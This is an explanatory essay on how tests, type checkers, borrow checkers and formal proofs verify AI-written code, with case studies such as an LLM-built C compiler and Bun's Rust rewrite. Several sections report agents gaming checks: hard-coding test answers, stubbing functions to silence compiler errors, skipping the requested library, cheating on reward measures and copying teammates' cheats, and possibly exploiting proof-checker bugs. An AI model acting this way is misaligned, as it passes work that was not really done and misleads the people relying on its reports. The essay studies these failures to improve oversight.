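Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly. Each time it exposed a mistranslation, he used a tool to shrink the random program to a few lines and gave the result to OpenAI's Codex so that it could repair the compiler. Most of the faults were basic errors in applying C's rules for whole numbers. In C, negating the unsigned 32-bit number 8 gives 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as −8. In another fault, the compiler ignored the effect of shortening a number. Cutting 256 down to eight bits leaves 0, and if the compiler still treats it as 256, the program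 can take the wrong branch.

After 11 fixes, no more mistranslations appeared in two overnight runs, the first with about 200,000 YARPGen programs and the second with about 200,000 Csmith programs.

The Csmith run is the stronger evidence because none of Regehr's fixes had been made in response to a Csmith failure, so Csmith served as a held-out test. The compiler's failure rate on Csmith programs fell from about 14 per cent to none in 200,000. By the rule of three, the repaired compiler probably mistranslates fewer than one Csmith program in 67,000. That limit applies only to the part of C that Csmith generates, and Regehr expected more faults outside it.

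Eleven repairs were enough for this part of the language. This result also counts against the most pessimistic view of hill-climbing, in which the compiler would be too specialised to its original tests for any small set of changes to make it work more generally. In a later essay, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) counts 34 mistranslation bugs "within easy reach", without explaining the difference from 11. He argues that the agents would have avoided them if both generators had been part of the original testing loop, and proposes giving agents several such checks at once.

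Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called it a competent textbook implementation, comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and a real milestone for AI. But he saw signs that the agents had aimed at passing tests rather than at general designs. skybrian-links' *The Claude C compiler* (2026) reproduces his examples, which include a "toy" code generator and a parser that recovers poorly from errors. In the most serious example, the compiler did not seem to read the system's header files, which declare the functions a program can call. Instead, the compiler's own code contained the parts of them that its tests needed. Lattner concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

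Lattner and Regehr looked at different things. Fixing the arithmetic rules took 11 changes, but reading arbitrary header files would require a component that the agents had avoided writing. Random programs that need few headers would not show that this component was missing.

A compiler must also reject invalid programs. Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) tested the LLM-generated compiler on rare features and corner cases from a book about C, and found that it handled many unusual features but failed to detect many errors. For example, it accepted arithmetic on whole data structures and two declarations of the same name in the same scope. Shape of Code attributes this to training data made up of code that compiles. Compiling the Linux kernel and the other open-source projects could not have exposed this weakness, because they are valid C, and a compiler that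 never rejects anything can still build them.

### Agents that write their own tests

Carlini's agents worked mainly against tests other people had written. In test-driven development, an agent usually writes the tests as well as the code, so the same misunderstanding can affect both.

*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, compares agents that followed a test-driven procedure with agents that did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several solutions to small business-logic tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them without being told how they were written. On the small and medium tasks, the two solutions written without the procedure usually ranked first and second. A test-driven solution ranked first only once, after the author strengthened the instructions, and another solution written with those instructions ranked last in the same round. On the largest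 task, the test-driven solutions ranked in the middle.

The mutation scores showed no clear advantage either. In one round they were 77 and 81 per cent for the test-driven solutions and 84 and 90 per cent for the others. The test-driven procedure used 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the difference in cost was probably smaller because many of those tokens were cheap re-reads.

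Writing a test first did not guarantee that it was independent of the code. In some sessions the agent got the "expected" answer by running the code under test, so the test could hardly fail. In one solution, a test required a total that added a number of employees to a sum in dollars. Opus suggested that agents not told to use test-driven development did better because they planned the whole design before writing anything, while the test-driven agents tended to leave out behaviour they hadn't thought to test. The comparison can't settle which procedure is better because it used so few solutions and an AI judge, and no agent followed test-driven development perfectly.

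A larger trial in September 2026 used hidden tests instead of a judge. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstandard, a compression format, in Rust. The trial ran each of 30 sets of instructions 160 times. Each set named a testing method, a tool or nothing in particular. Agents told to use test-driven development wrote about twice as many tests as agents with no instructions about testing, but fewer of their programs passed the whole hidden suite.

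Having many tests did not help, partly because some used inputs that a faulty program could handle correctly. Zstandard can split part of its data into four streams, with a small table of where each begins. Test-driven agents often tested this with four identical streams, so a program that confused one stream with another could still pass. Other agents were testing code that must read bits in reverse order, but used a pattern that is the same in both directions. The leap-year tests for 2023, 2024 and 1900 have the same weakness, since a program with the faulty rule passes all three.

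Telling agents to use another method seldom helped much. Most agents told to use fuzzing fed the program random bytes, which it rejected as invalid before reaching the difficult code. Only 10 of the 160 runs generated structured inputs, and half of those found real bugs. Agents told to use proof tools mostly proved simple facts about arithmetic that had little to do with the bugs. The sets of instructions mostly produced similar results, so their exact ranking means little. The trial measured what agents do when told to use a method, not how well the method works when experts use it.

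### Tests as source code

Some programmers are more optimistic about the same developments. Doug Turnbull argues that in AI coding, tests become the actual source code, and agents "compile" programs from them. On this view, developers no longer need to read the program. They maintain the tests, which state what the program must do, and when an agent gets something wrong, they add the missing test.

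JustHTML is the best case for this view. Emil Stenström used coding agents to write this Python parser for HTML5, the language of web pages. Stenström (2025) reports in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* that it passes 100 per cent of html5lib, an existing public test suite. The blogger and programmer Simon Willison notes that Stenström connected the 9,200-test suite almost from the start.

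The same tests then helped to produce versions in other languages. *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) describes making a JavaScript version in four and a half hours, starting from two prompts. That version also passes the 9,200 tests. Three days later, *swift-justhtml* (Willison, 2025) listed further versions in OCaml and Swift.

HTML5 suits this method unusually well. Its specification defines what a parser must do even with badly broken pages, and many people had already worked on the tests. The agent that wrote the code chose neither the test cases nor the expected results. Most programs start without a comparable specification or test suite.

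The code also drew on sources other than the tests. Willison's agent had the Python version to translate, and the models had learned about HTML parsers in training. Willison stresses how much ordinary software engineering went into the Python version over several months. Regehr points out that Stenström's agent first produced a poor design, that Stenström corrected it by guiding the agent through a reorganisation, and that he later added a fuzzer.

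The comparison with source code fails because source code determines what a program does on every input, while a test suite only determines what it should do on the inputs tested. Two versions of JustHTML can both pass all 9,200 tests and still parse some other page differently. An agent has to fill such gaps from the specification, the existing code or its training. Turnbull is right that a failure means somebody left out a test, but nobody can list the missing tests in advance.

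Tests can also fail to capture what the developer asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a reusable software library. When they could run the tests while working, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and either left the library unused or did not write it. Without the tests, they wrote an incomplete library, and the demonstration worked less well.

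### Deliberate gaming

An agent can also raise its score by means it has reason to know are illegitimate, which researchers call reward hacking. It may write code that recognises the tests, or interfere with whatever calculates the score. Regehr reports seeing agents leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig a coverage measurement and hard-code the answers to specific tests.

Held-out tests catch hard-coded answers, because those answers don't fit new inputs. They don't catch interference with the scoring, so developers also have to keep the scorer and its results where the agent can't change them.

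Current models cheat at widely different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating (per cent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
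| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that those two companies' models had the seven lowest rates. The scenarios cover several kinds of ordinary tasks, and the rates include other violations, such as deleting a file another team was using. The rates therefore don't measure the chance that a given model will cheat on a given test suite.

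That chance also depends on the instructions and on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

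A low rate of cheating can matter on difficult tasks. If an agent honestly solves 60 per cent of its tasks and passes another 4 per cent by cheating, about one pass in 16 is false. If it honestly solves only 5 per cent of a harder set and again passes 4 per cent by cheating, nearly half of its passes are false.

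## What type checkers and borrow checkers guarantee

A type checker analyzes a program without running it, and its results hold for every input, while a test suite checks the program only on the inputs the suite contains. But a type checker checks only certain properties, such as whether the program ever adds a number to a piece of text, and it rejects some programs that would run correctly.

### One check for every input

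A very small language is enough to show how this works. Its programs are expressions, and the checker gives an expression a type only if it fits one of these rules:

| Expression | Type | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, … | Number | none |
| true, false | Boolean | none |
| *a* + *b* | Number | *a* and *b* are Numbers |
| *a* < *b* | Boolean | *a* and *b* are Numbers |
| if *c* then *a* else *b* | the type of *a* and *b* | *c* is a Boolean, and *a* and *b* have the same type |

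The computer runs an expression by simplifying it one step at a time. For example, 2 + 3 becomes 5, 2 < 3 becomes true, and "if true then *a* else *b*" becomes *a*. The run finishes when only a number, true or false is left. It is stuck if something else is left and no step applies, as with true + 1. A real processor might instead continue with a meaningless result.

A type system is sound if no program it accepts ever gets stuck. The usual proof, which follows work by Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen in 1994, has two parts:

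- **Progress:** an expression that has a type is either finished or can take another step.
- **Preservation:** if an expression that has a type takes a step, the result has the same type.

The checker accepts *a* + *b* only if both parts have type Number. If one part is unfinished, it can take a step, by the same argument applied to a smaller expression. If both are finished, they must be plain numbers, because true and false have a different type. The computer can then add them, and the result is a Number. In "if *c* then *a* else *b*", *c* can only finish as true or false, and the branch that remains has the same type as the whole expression. Every step leaves an expression that still has a type, so there is always a next step until the run is finished.

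To allow for input, let *x* stand for any number and give it the type Number. The checker accepts "if *x* < 1753 then 0 else *x* + 1" after examining each part once. The rules use only the type of *x*, so the checker accepts the program whether *x* is 5 or 5 billion. The work depends on the length of the program, not the number of inputs. Random tests would almost certainly miss a type error that occurs for only one input in 2<sup>64</sup>, but the checker finds it because it examines every branch.

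The checker accepts code that computes a wrong answer of the right type, such as *x* + 2 in place of *x* + 1. In a language with loops, a sound type system also usually accepts programs that run forever, since such a program always has a next step. Some popular type checkers are not sound. The designers of TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, deliberately gave up soundness for convenience.

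### Correct programs that a checker rejects

The following expression gives 6 for every *x*, because no number is less than itself:

> (if *x* < *x* then true else 5) + 1

The checker rejects it because the two branches have different types. A more precise checker could detect that the first branch never runs. An algorithm could do this in every case for a language as small as this one, but not for a language that can express any computation. In such a language, a program that runs any other program *M* and then computes true + 1 gets stuck exactly when *M* stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether a program gets stuck could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

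A sound checker that always reaches a verdict must therefore reject some programs that would never go wrong. Programmers can usually rewrite the code in a form the checker accepts, here by returning 5 in both branches. Richer type systems can express more, even the leap-year rule, but the programmer may then have to supply a proof.

### Ownership and borrowing

Most type systems do not track whether memory is still in use. In C, C++ and Zig, a program often has to free memory explicitly, and a pointer to that memory keeps the same type afterwards. If the program then follows the pointer, it may read whatever another part of the program has since stored there. Programmers call this a use-after-free, and attackers can often exploit it.

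Rust's borrow checker is the part of the compiler that enforces rules on who may read, change or free a piece of memory. The main rules are:

- Each value has one owner, such as a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value.
- Assigning a value such as a list to another variable moves it, and the program can no longer use the old name.
- A reference borrows a value without owning it. A value may have any number of shared references, which normally allow only reading, or one exclusive reference, which also allows changes, but never both at once.
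- No reference may outlive the value it refers to.

This short program breaks the rule about shared and exclusive references:

```rust
let mut years = vec![1900, 2000];  // line 1
let first = &years[0];             // line 2
years.push(2100);                  // line 3
println!("{}", first);             // line 4
```

Line 1 creates a list with room for two numbers, and `years` owns it. Line 2 takes a shared reference to the first number. Line 3 adds a third number, but the list is full, so `push` copies it to a larger block of memory and frees the old block. Line 4 then reads through `first`, which still points to the freed block. The equivalent C++ program compiles, and it may still print 1900 if nothing has overwritten the old block, so a test could pass.

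The Rust compiler rejects the program. `push` requires an exclusive reference to the list, but the shared reference from line 2 is in use until line 4. If the programmer moves line 4 above line 3, the program compiles.

The borrow checker uses only the declared type of `push`, which requires exclusive access, and doesn't examine the code inside the function. It therefore also rejects a version in which line 1 reserves room for three numbers, even though `push` would then leave the list where it is and `first` would remain valid.

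The same rules prevent a double free, in which a program frees the same block of memory twice. After `let copy = years`, only `copy` owns the list, so only `copy` frees it. The rules also prevent data races, in which two threads use the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them writes to it.

| Fault | What happens in safe Rust |
|---|---|
| Use-after-free, double free or data race | The compiler rejects the program |
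| Reading past the end of a list | The program panics, meaning that it stops with an error |
| A sum too large for its integer type | By default, debug builds panic and release builds wrap round |
| Memory leak | Possible, for example when two values keep each other alive |
| Deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever | Possible |
| Wrong answer | Possible |

Preventing data races does not prevent every timing fault. Two threads that add 1 to a shared counter can still lose one of the additions if each locks the counter once to read it and again to write the new value.

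### Unsafe code and the RustBelt proof

The compiler cannot check some necessary operations, such as calling a C library or following a raw pointer, so Rust allows them only in code marked `unsafe`. According to Rust's *Behavior considered undefined*, undefined behaviour is still forbidden in this code, but the programmer is responsible for avoiding it. If a program has undefined behaviour, such as a use-after-free, the language guarantees nothing about what the program does next. Unsafe code is sound if no safe code that uses it can cause undefined behaviour.

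Even `push` relies on unsafe code, so the guarantee for safe programs depends on the libraries they use. A proof by progress and preservation can't cover those libraries, because it applies only to code that follows the typing rules. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) instead defines, for each type, what its values must do to uphold the type's guarantees. It proves that the typing rules respect these definitions, and that several standard libraries containing unsafe code do too. Any program that combines safe code with those libraries is therefore free of undefined behaviour. The whole proof was verified with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. The work also exposed a mistake in a standard library type for locks that had allowed data races in safe code.

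RustBelt's theorem covers a simplified version of Rust without some features, including traits, which describe operations that several types share. It doesn't cover the compiler or unsafe code that other programmers write. One compiler bug, reported in 2015, let entirely safe code create a reference to freed memory and remained open for years. There is still no formal model of everything that unsafe code may do.

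Programmers can test unsafe code with Miri, a tool that runs a program and reports undefined behaviour. According to its documentation, Miri covers only particular executions, so, like any test of a sample, it can show that code is unsound but not that it is sound.

### Rewriting Bun in Rust

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days, checking their work with both a compiler and a large test suite. Bun is a large program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. The main account of the work comes from Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who is not a neutral source. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

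In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he wanted to stop a steady stream of memory bugs. JavaScript frees memory automatically and Zig does not, so Bun had to combine the two methods. The team ran its tests on every change with a sanitizer, which detects memory errors as a program runs, and Sumner says they also fuzzed Bun around the clock. Yet his sample of 13 bugs fixed in version 1.3.14 includes four use-after-frees, a double free, two out-of-bounds memory accesses, a race between threads and five leaks. One use-after-free occurred when a program reset a compression stream while another thread was still writing to it, so a test would have needed the right timing to reveal it.

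Sumner first agreed on a translation guide with Claude and tried the process on three files. Up to 64 agents then translated all 1,448 Zig files, about 535,000 lines. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied their corrections. None of the code worked at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and some of them removed errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. A compiler can accept a function that does nothing, so agents can optimise for a clean compilation just as they do for passing tests. Sumner had to change the instructions to stop them from using stand-ins.

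The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked for both versions. When the agents first ran the suite on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and eventually every test passed on all six platforms. On Debian Linux the suite made 1,386,826 assertions in 60,624 tests, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. He estimates that the work would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or taken three engineers a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists an "extremely robust test suite" among the conditions for repeating the rewrite.

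The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One of the affected lines had roughly this form in Rust:

> debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)

The call to `insert_stale` adds a file to a list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it, and the assertion checks the result. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always makes the call inside it. In Rust, release builds leave out `debug_assert!` and everything in its brackets. The released program therefore never added the file, and page updates failed in some projects, although debug builds worked. The Rust compiler accepted the line because it has the right types and breaks no borrowing rule.

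In another case, an agent had left a placeholder that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. The lower limit also exposed an indexing error copied from the Zig code. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks and would have written past the end of an array. The Rust version panicked, which protects memory but stops the program.

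In July, about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that called C libraries or followed pointers from C++. Review caught one serious mistake in such code before release. Bun called libuv, a C library, to close a pipe. Libuv closes pipes later, so it kept a pointer to the pipe and would free the memory when it finished. But the Rust variable that owned the pipe went out of scope immediately, which freed the memory first. This would have caused a use-after-free and then a double free. The code compiled because its types did not record that libuv would keep the pointer. The fix gave up Rust's ownership of the pipe, so that only libuv's callback freed it.

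### Critics and later releases

Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code that he calls unreviewed. He also disputes the account of the earlier checks, saying that Bun's developers had told his team they were not fuzzing anything. He argues that the way to remove bugs is to spend engineering time finding them, whatever the language.

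Besides the test suite, Sumner relied on two AI reviewers that checked every line, his own reading of much of the code, and the Rust compiler, which ruled out many memory errors that the tests had missed. But the compiler could not show that Bun still behaved as before. The test suite and the reviews were the main evidence for that, and both missed 19 regressions.

The number of unsafe blocks in a Rust program matters less than whether the code inside them is sound, because one unsound function can make any safe code that calls it go wrong. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, argued that the number of unsafe blocks in Bun suggests the rewrite did not deliver the promised memory safety. Bun had at least one unsound function in May. As Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes, safe code could create a value called a PathString from a block of memory, free the block,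 and then get a reference to it from the PathString. The borrow checker could not detect this because the unsafe code inside PathString had discarded the link between the reference and the block's owner. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) notes a proposal to mark the responsible function as unsafe, which would warn programmers who call it but would not show that they use it correctly.

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI agents produced a week after the port was merged, also found safe functions that were "wrong today". It estimated that the team could convert about 9,300 unsafe sites to safe code, leaving about 4,000. The port was therefore not memory-safe from the start. The `unsafe` marks do show auditors where to begin, and Zig has no equivalent.

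Some of the danger will remain as long as Bun depends on C and C++. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), written with two AI models as technical arbiters, notes that Rust cannot check whether a pointer into the C++ JavaScript engine is still valid. It favours the rewrite but says stricter interfaces in Zig might have brought some of the same benefits.

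Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy. Version 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, followed on 20 August. Bun (2026) reports that it fixed over 2,900 issues, but that total is hard to interpret because it also reflects months of other work by people and agents. Sumner's example of an improvement is the fix for a leak of about 3 megabytes each time a program used Bun to bundle a project. After 2,000 builds, the old version used 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609. An earlier attempt to fix the leak in Zig had stalled, partly because Zig has no automatic cleanup.

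Later releases show which faults remain possible. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 fixed issues, at least 13 of them labelled as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, some network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. The notes don't specify how many of the 13 came from the port, and the many features added in 1.4.0 may have caused some of them. Two other fixes were for bugs involving native add-ons, which are extensions usually written in C or C++. One bug could cause a crash on freed memory, and the other could free memory still in use.

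Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe a leak, a panic while installing packages and a file descriptor that the program closed twice. A file descriptor is the number an operating system assigns to an open file. Closing it twice can close an unrelated file that has since received the same number. Rust can prevent this if the program stores the number in a type that owns the file, but not if the program stores it as an ordinary integer.

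Bun 1.4.3 added a TypeScript type checker ported from Microsoft's. It passes all 51,210 tests in TypeScript's conformance suite, but Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that "conformance tests aren't enough" for such a complex program. So the team also used differential testing. They deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and required both checkers to report the same errors in the same places.

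### Measured effects

Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, tested whether type errors help agents repair code. They took ten correct programs in a small teaching language and made six versions of every program, each with a single type error. An agent then tried to repair each version with one of four kinds of feedback. In one, the type checker was off and the agent saw only test failures. In the other three, it saw a type error, with varying detail, until the code passed the type checker, and then it saw the test results. The table gives the percentage of successful repairs. The last column is for programs in which the researchers replaced every name with two meaningless letters.

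| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test failures only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
| Short type error | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
| Type error with one location | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| Type error with all related expressions | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

Detailed type errors helped most in all three columns, but with meaningless names, a short type error helped less than test failures. A type error often points towards the cause of a fault, whereas a failed test shows only a symptom. The experiment also favours type checking, because every planted fault was a type error and the agent was instructed to fix a type error even when the checker was off.

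Of the 872 attempts by the Qwen model that ended with code the type checker accepted, 854 (97.9 per cent) also passed every test. Each program had been correct before the experimenters changed one expression, so undoing that change was enough to restore it. This limits how far the result supports the saying that if a program type-checks, it probably works. In an earlier version of the experiment, some faults were in code that the tests never ran, so an agent could satisfy both the type checker and the tests by replacing the faulty expression with any value of the right type, such as 42.

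Studies of ordinary bugs give a much lower figure. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr examined 400 bugs that JavaScript programmers had added to public projects and later fixed. They added type annotations to the faulty code and ran two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript, each of which detected 15 per cent of the bugs. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021) also found 15 per cent for the Python type checker mypy. These figures leave out mistakes that programmers corrected before sharing their code, so they understate how much a type checker helps during development. They still suggest that these tools would miss most bugs that reach a shared project.

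For memory errors, the best evidence comes from Android. Google has written a growing share of Android's new code in Rust while keeping most of the old C and C++. *Rust in Android* (November 2025) reported that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. By then, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, a fault in unsafe code that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

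One case is too few to give a precise rate. By a calculation like the rule of three, the true rate could be nearly 1 per million lines, still about a thousand times lower than for C and C++. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, the same share as in Bun, so having that much unsafe code does not necessarily cancel the benefit. Google also withdrew medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, which suggests that Rust's advantage extends beyond memory errors. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The Rust code is newer, so researchers and attackers have had less time to search it for faults.

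## Proofs that cover every input

A type checker covers every input, but only for the properties built into its rules. A proof can cover every input for any precisely stated property, including that a program always gives the right answer. But somebody has to find the proof, and its conclusion holds only for the specification as written.

### A proof about a loop

One of the leap-year functions above subtracted 400 from the year until it reached exactly zero, so for 2023 it ran forever. This version stops once the number is below 400:

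```
r = y
while r >= 400:
    r = r - 400
return (r == 0) or (4 divides r and 100 does not)
```

The precondition, which the input must satisfy, is that *y* is a whole number 1753 or greater. The postcondition, which the output must satisfy, is that the function returns true exactly when *y* is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100.

The loop runs four times for 1753 and 2,500 times for the year 1,000,000. To reason about all these runs at once, we need an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop:

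> *r* ≥ 0, and *y* − *r* is a multiple of 400

The proof is an induction on the number of times the loop has run.

- **Start:** *r* equals *y*, so *r* is positive and *y* − *r* is 0, which is a multiple of 400.
- **Each round:** suppose the invariant holds and *r* is at least 400. Subtracting 400 leaves *r* at zero or above and increases *y* − *r* by 400, so the invariant still holds.
- **End:** the loop stops only when *r* is below 400. By the invariant, *r* is then between 0 and 399 and differs from *y* by a multiple of 400.
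- **Termination:** *r* falls by 400 each round and never goes below zero, so the loop must stop.

Since 4 and 100 divide 400, each divides *r* exactly when it divides *y*, and *r* is 0 exactly when 400 divides *y*. The last line therefore returns the right answer for every year in the domain, although no step of the proof involves a particular year.

The same argument fails for the faulty functions. The version that stops only when *r* is exactly zero continues when *r* is 23, which makes *r* negative and breaks the invariant. If the programmer leaves out "*r* == 0", the induction still works, but the last step of the proof fails because the function returns false for 2000.

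An invariant can be true but too weak to establish the postcondition. For example, "*r* ≥ 0" holds in every round but doesn't connect *r* with *y*. Finding a strong enough invariant is often the hardest part of the proof. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. For 123, its two variables go from 123 and 0 to 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The invariant is that neither variable is negative and that continuing the reversal from the current pair gives the expected answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes.

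### Checking a proof and finding one

A machine-checked proof is a finite text in which every step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a program can check it mechanically by comparing each step with the rules. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a relatively small component called the kernel checks proofs through a form of type checking.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A computer could list all possible texts in order of length and check each one, so it would eventually find a proof if one exists. But the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, and if there is no proof, the search never ends.

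Some correct programs have no proof in a given proof system. The earlier leap-year function, for example, runs another program *M* for *y* steps and is correct exactly when *M* never stops. Suppose every correct function of this kind had a proof. A computer could then determine whether *M* ever stops by alternately checking the next possible proof and testing the next year until it found either a valid proof or a wrong answer. But no algorithm can determine this for every program.

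As Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues explain in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a proof checker only checks a proof that somebody supplies for one program. Proofs are still useful because the checker doesn't have to decide whether programs in general are correct.

### The trusted base

According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee from an accepted Lean proof depends on the theorem's statement, the permitted axioms and Lean's kernel. A guarantee about running software also depends on the compiler, the operating system and the processor, among other things.

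If the program is in another language, somebody also has to translate it. Serbanuta and colleagues translated Rust programs into Lean and proved theorems about the translations. To check the translation step, they ran 19,555 test cases through both versions of 105 programs, and the outputs always agreed. This is good evidence, but it comes from a sample, so part of the guarantee still depends on testing.

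An AI agent that writes proofs might try to get credit without proving the theorem. It could weaken the statement, add the conclusion as an axiom, or use "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. Both teams prevented this by keeping the statement fixed, rejecting "sorry" and allowing only listed axioms.

These precautions don't help if the kernel itself is faulty. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it and reported no extra axioms, according to Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026). The kernel had failed to check part of an unusual data type, which made it possible to prove any statement, including 0 = 1. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that an independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, which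 Kumar's proof also exploited. Lean's developers issued a fix within days. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, warned that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting such faults.

Triggering this bug took a specially built program, so an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger one like it. But an agent that benefits from getting proofs accepted may have a reason to look for such bugs.

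Users can also enlarge the trusted base by choice. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short false proof that Lean accepted because its compiled code disagreed with its logical definitions. When a program requests one byte at an impossibly distant position in a text, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that trusts the compiler. Use of this option appears as an extra axiom when a user has Lean list a theorem's axioms.

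### How often AI systems can prove programs correct

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that AI coding benchmarks should require proofs because no finite test suite can rule out faults on inputs it doesn't test. They measured how often a model could prove its own program correct on two collections of small Lean tasks, Verina and VeriBench, each with formal specifications and tests.

The model wrote a program from the specification. If the program compiled and passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and received Lean's error messages after each failure. If all of these failed, it had up to 50 more attempts to prove that some permitted input gave a wrong result. The table gives the number of programs with each outcome.

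| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, neither proved | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

Across the four columns, 382 programs passed their tests and the models proved none of them wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues think most of the programs probably were correct, and every one they inspected was. If the models' search for counterexamples had been certain to find any fault, finding none in 382 programs would put the share of wrong programs below about 1 per cent. Nobody knows how reliable the search was, so the result doesn't support that limit. It also gives no evidence that these tests accepted wrong programs. The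 experiment does show that the models could rarely supply a proof.

Six real bugs from SWE-bench projects give Amrollahi and colleagues better evidence for their position. In each case the faulty code passed the project's tests but violated a formal specification. One bug was in a function that should list the derangements of a list, the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the list instead of the original, so for the list 1, 0 it accepted 1, 0 itself. The specification requires every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original in every position. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a function that accepts nothing would also satisfy it. They selected these six examples from about twenty attempts, so the examples don't show how many such bugs a short specification could catch.

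The low proof rates in the table are out of date. Ganguly and colleagues reported in October 2026 that their system, which runs Claude Fable 5, had proved or disproved the required statement for all 189 Verina tasks. *Eureka* (2026) gives rates of 84.7 per cent or more for four systems whose agents revise proofs using Lean's feedback. The Stanford experiment also used feedback, so stronger models and better tools for trying out partial proofs probably explain much of the improvement.

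Ganguly and colleagues report that an earlier system from the company Harmonic settled 183 of the Verina statements and proved 160 of them. It must therefore have disproved the other 23, about one in eight, so the benchmark included false statements to be proved. This is some reason to suspect that the Stanford search missed counterexamples, although the two systems did not examine the same programs.

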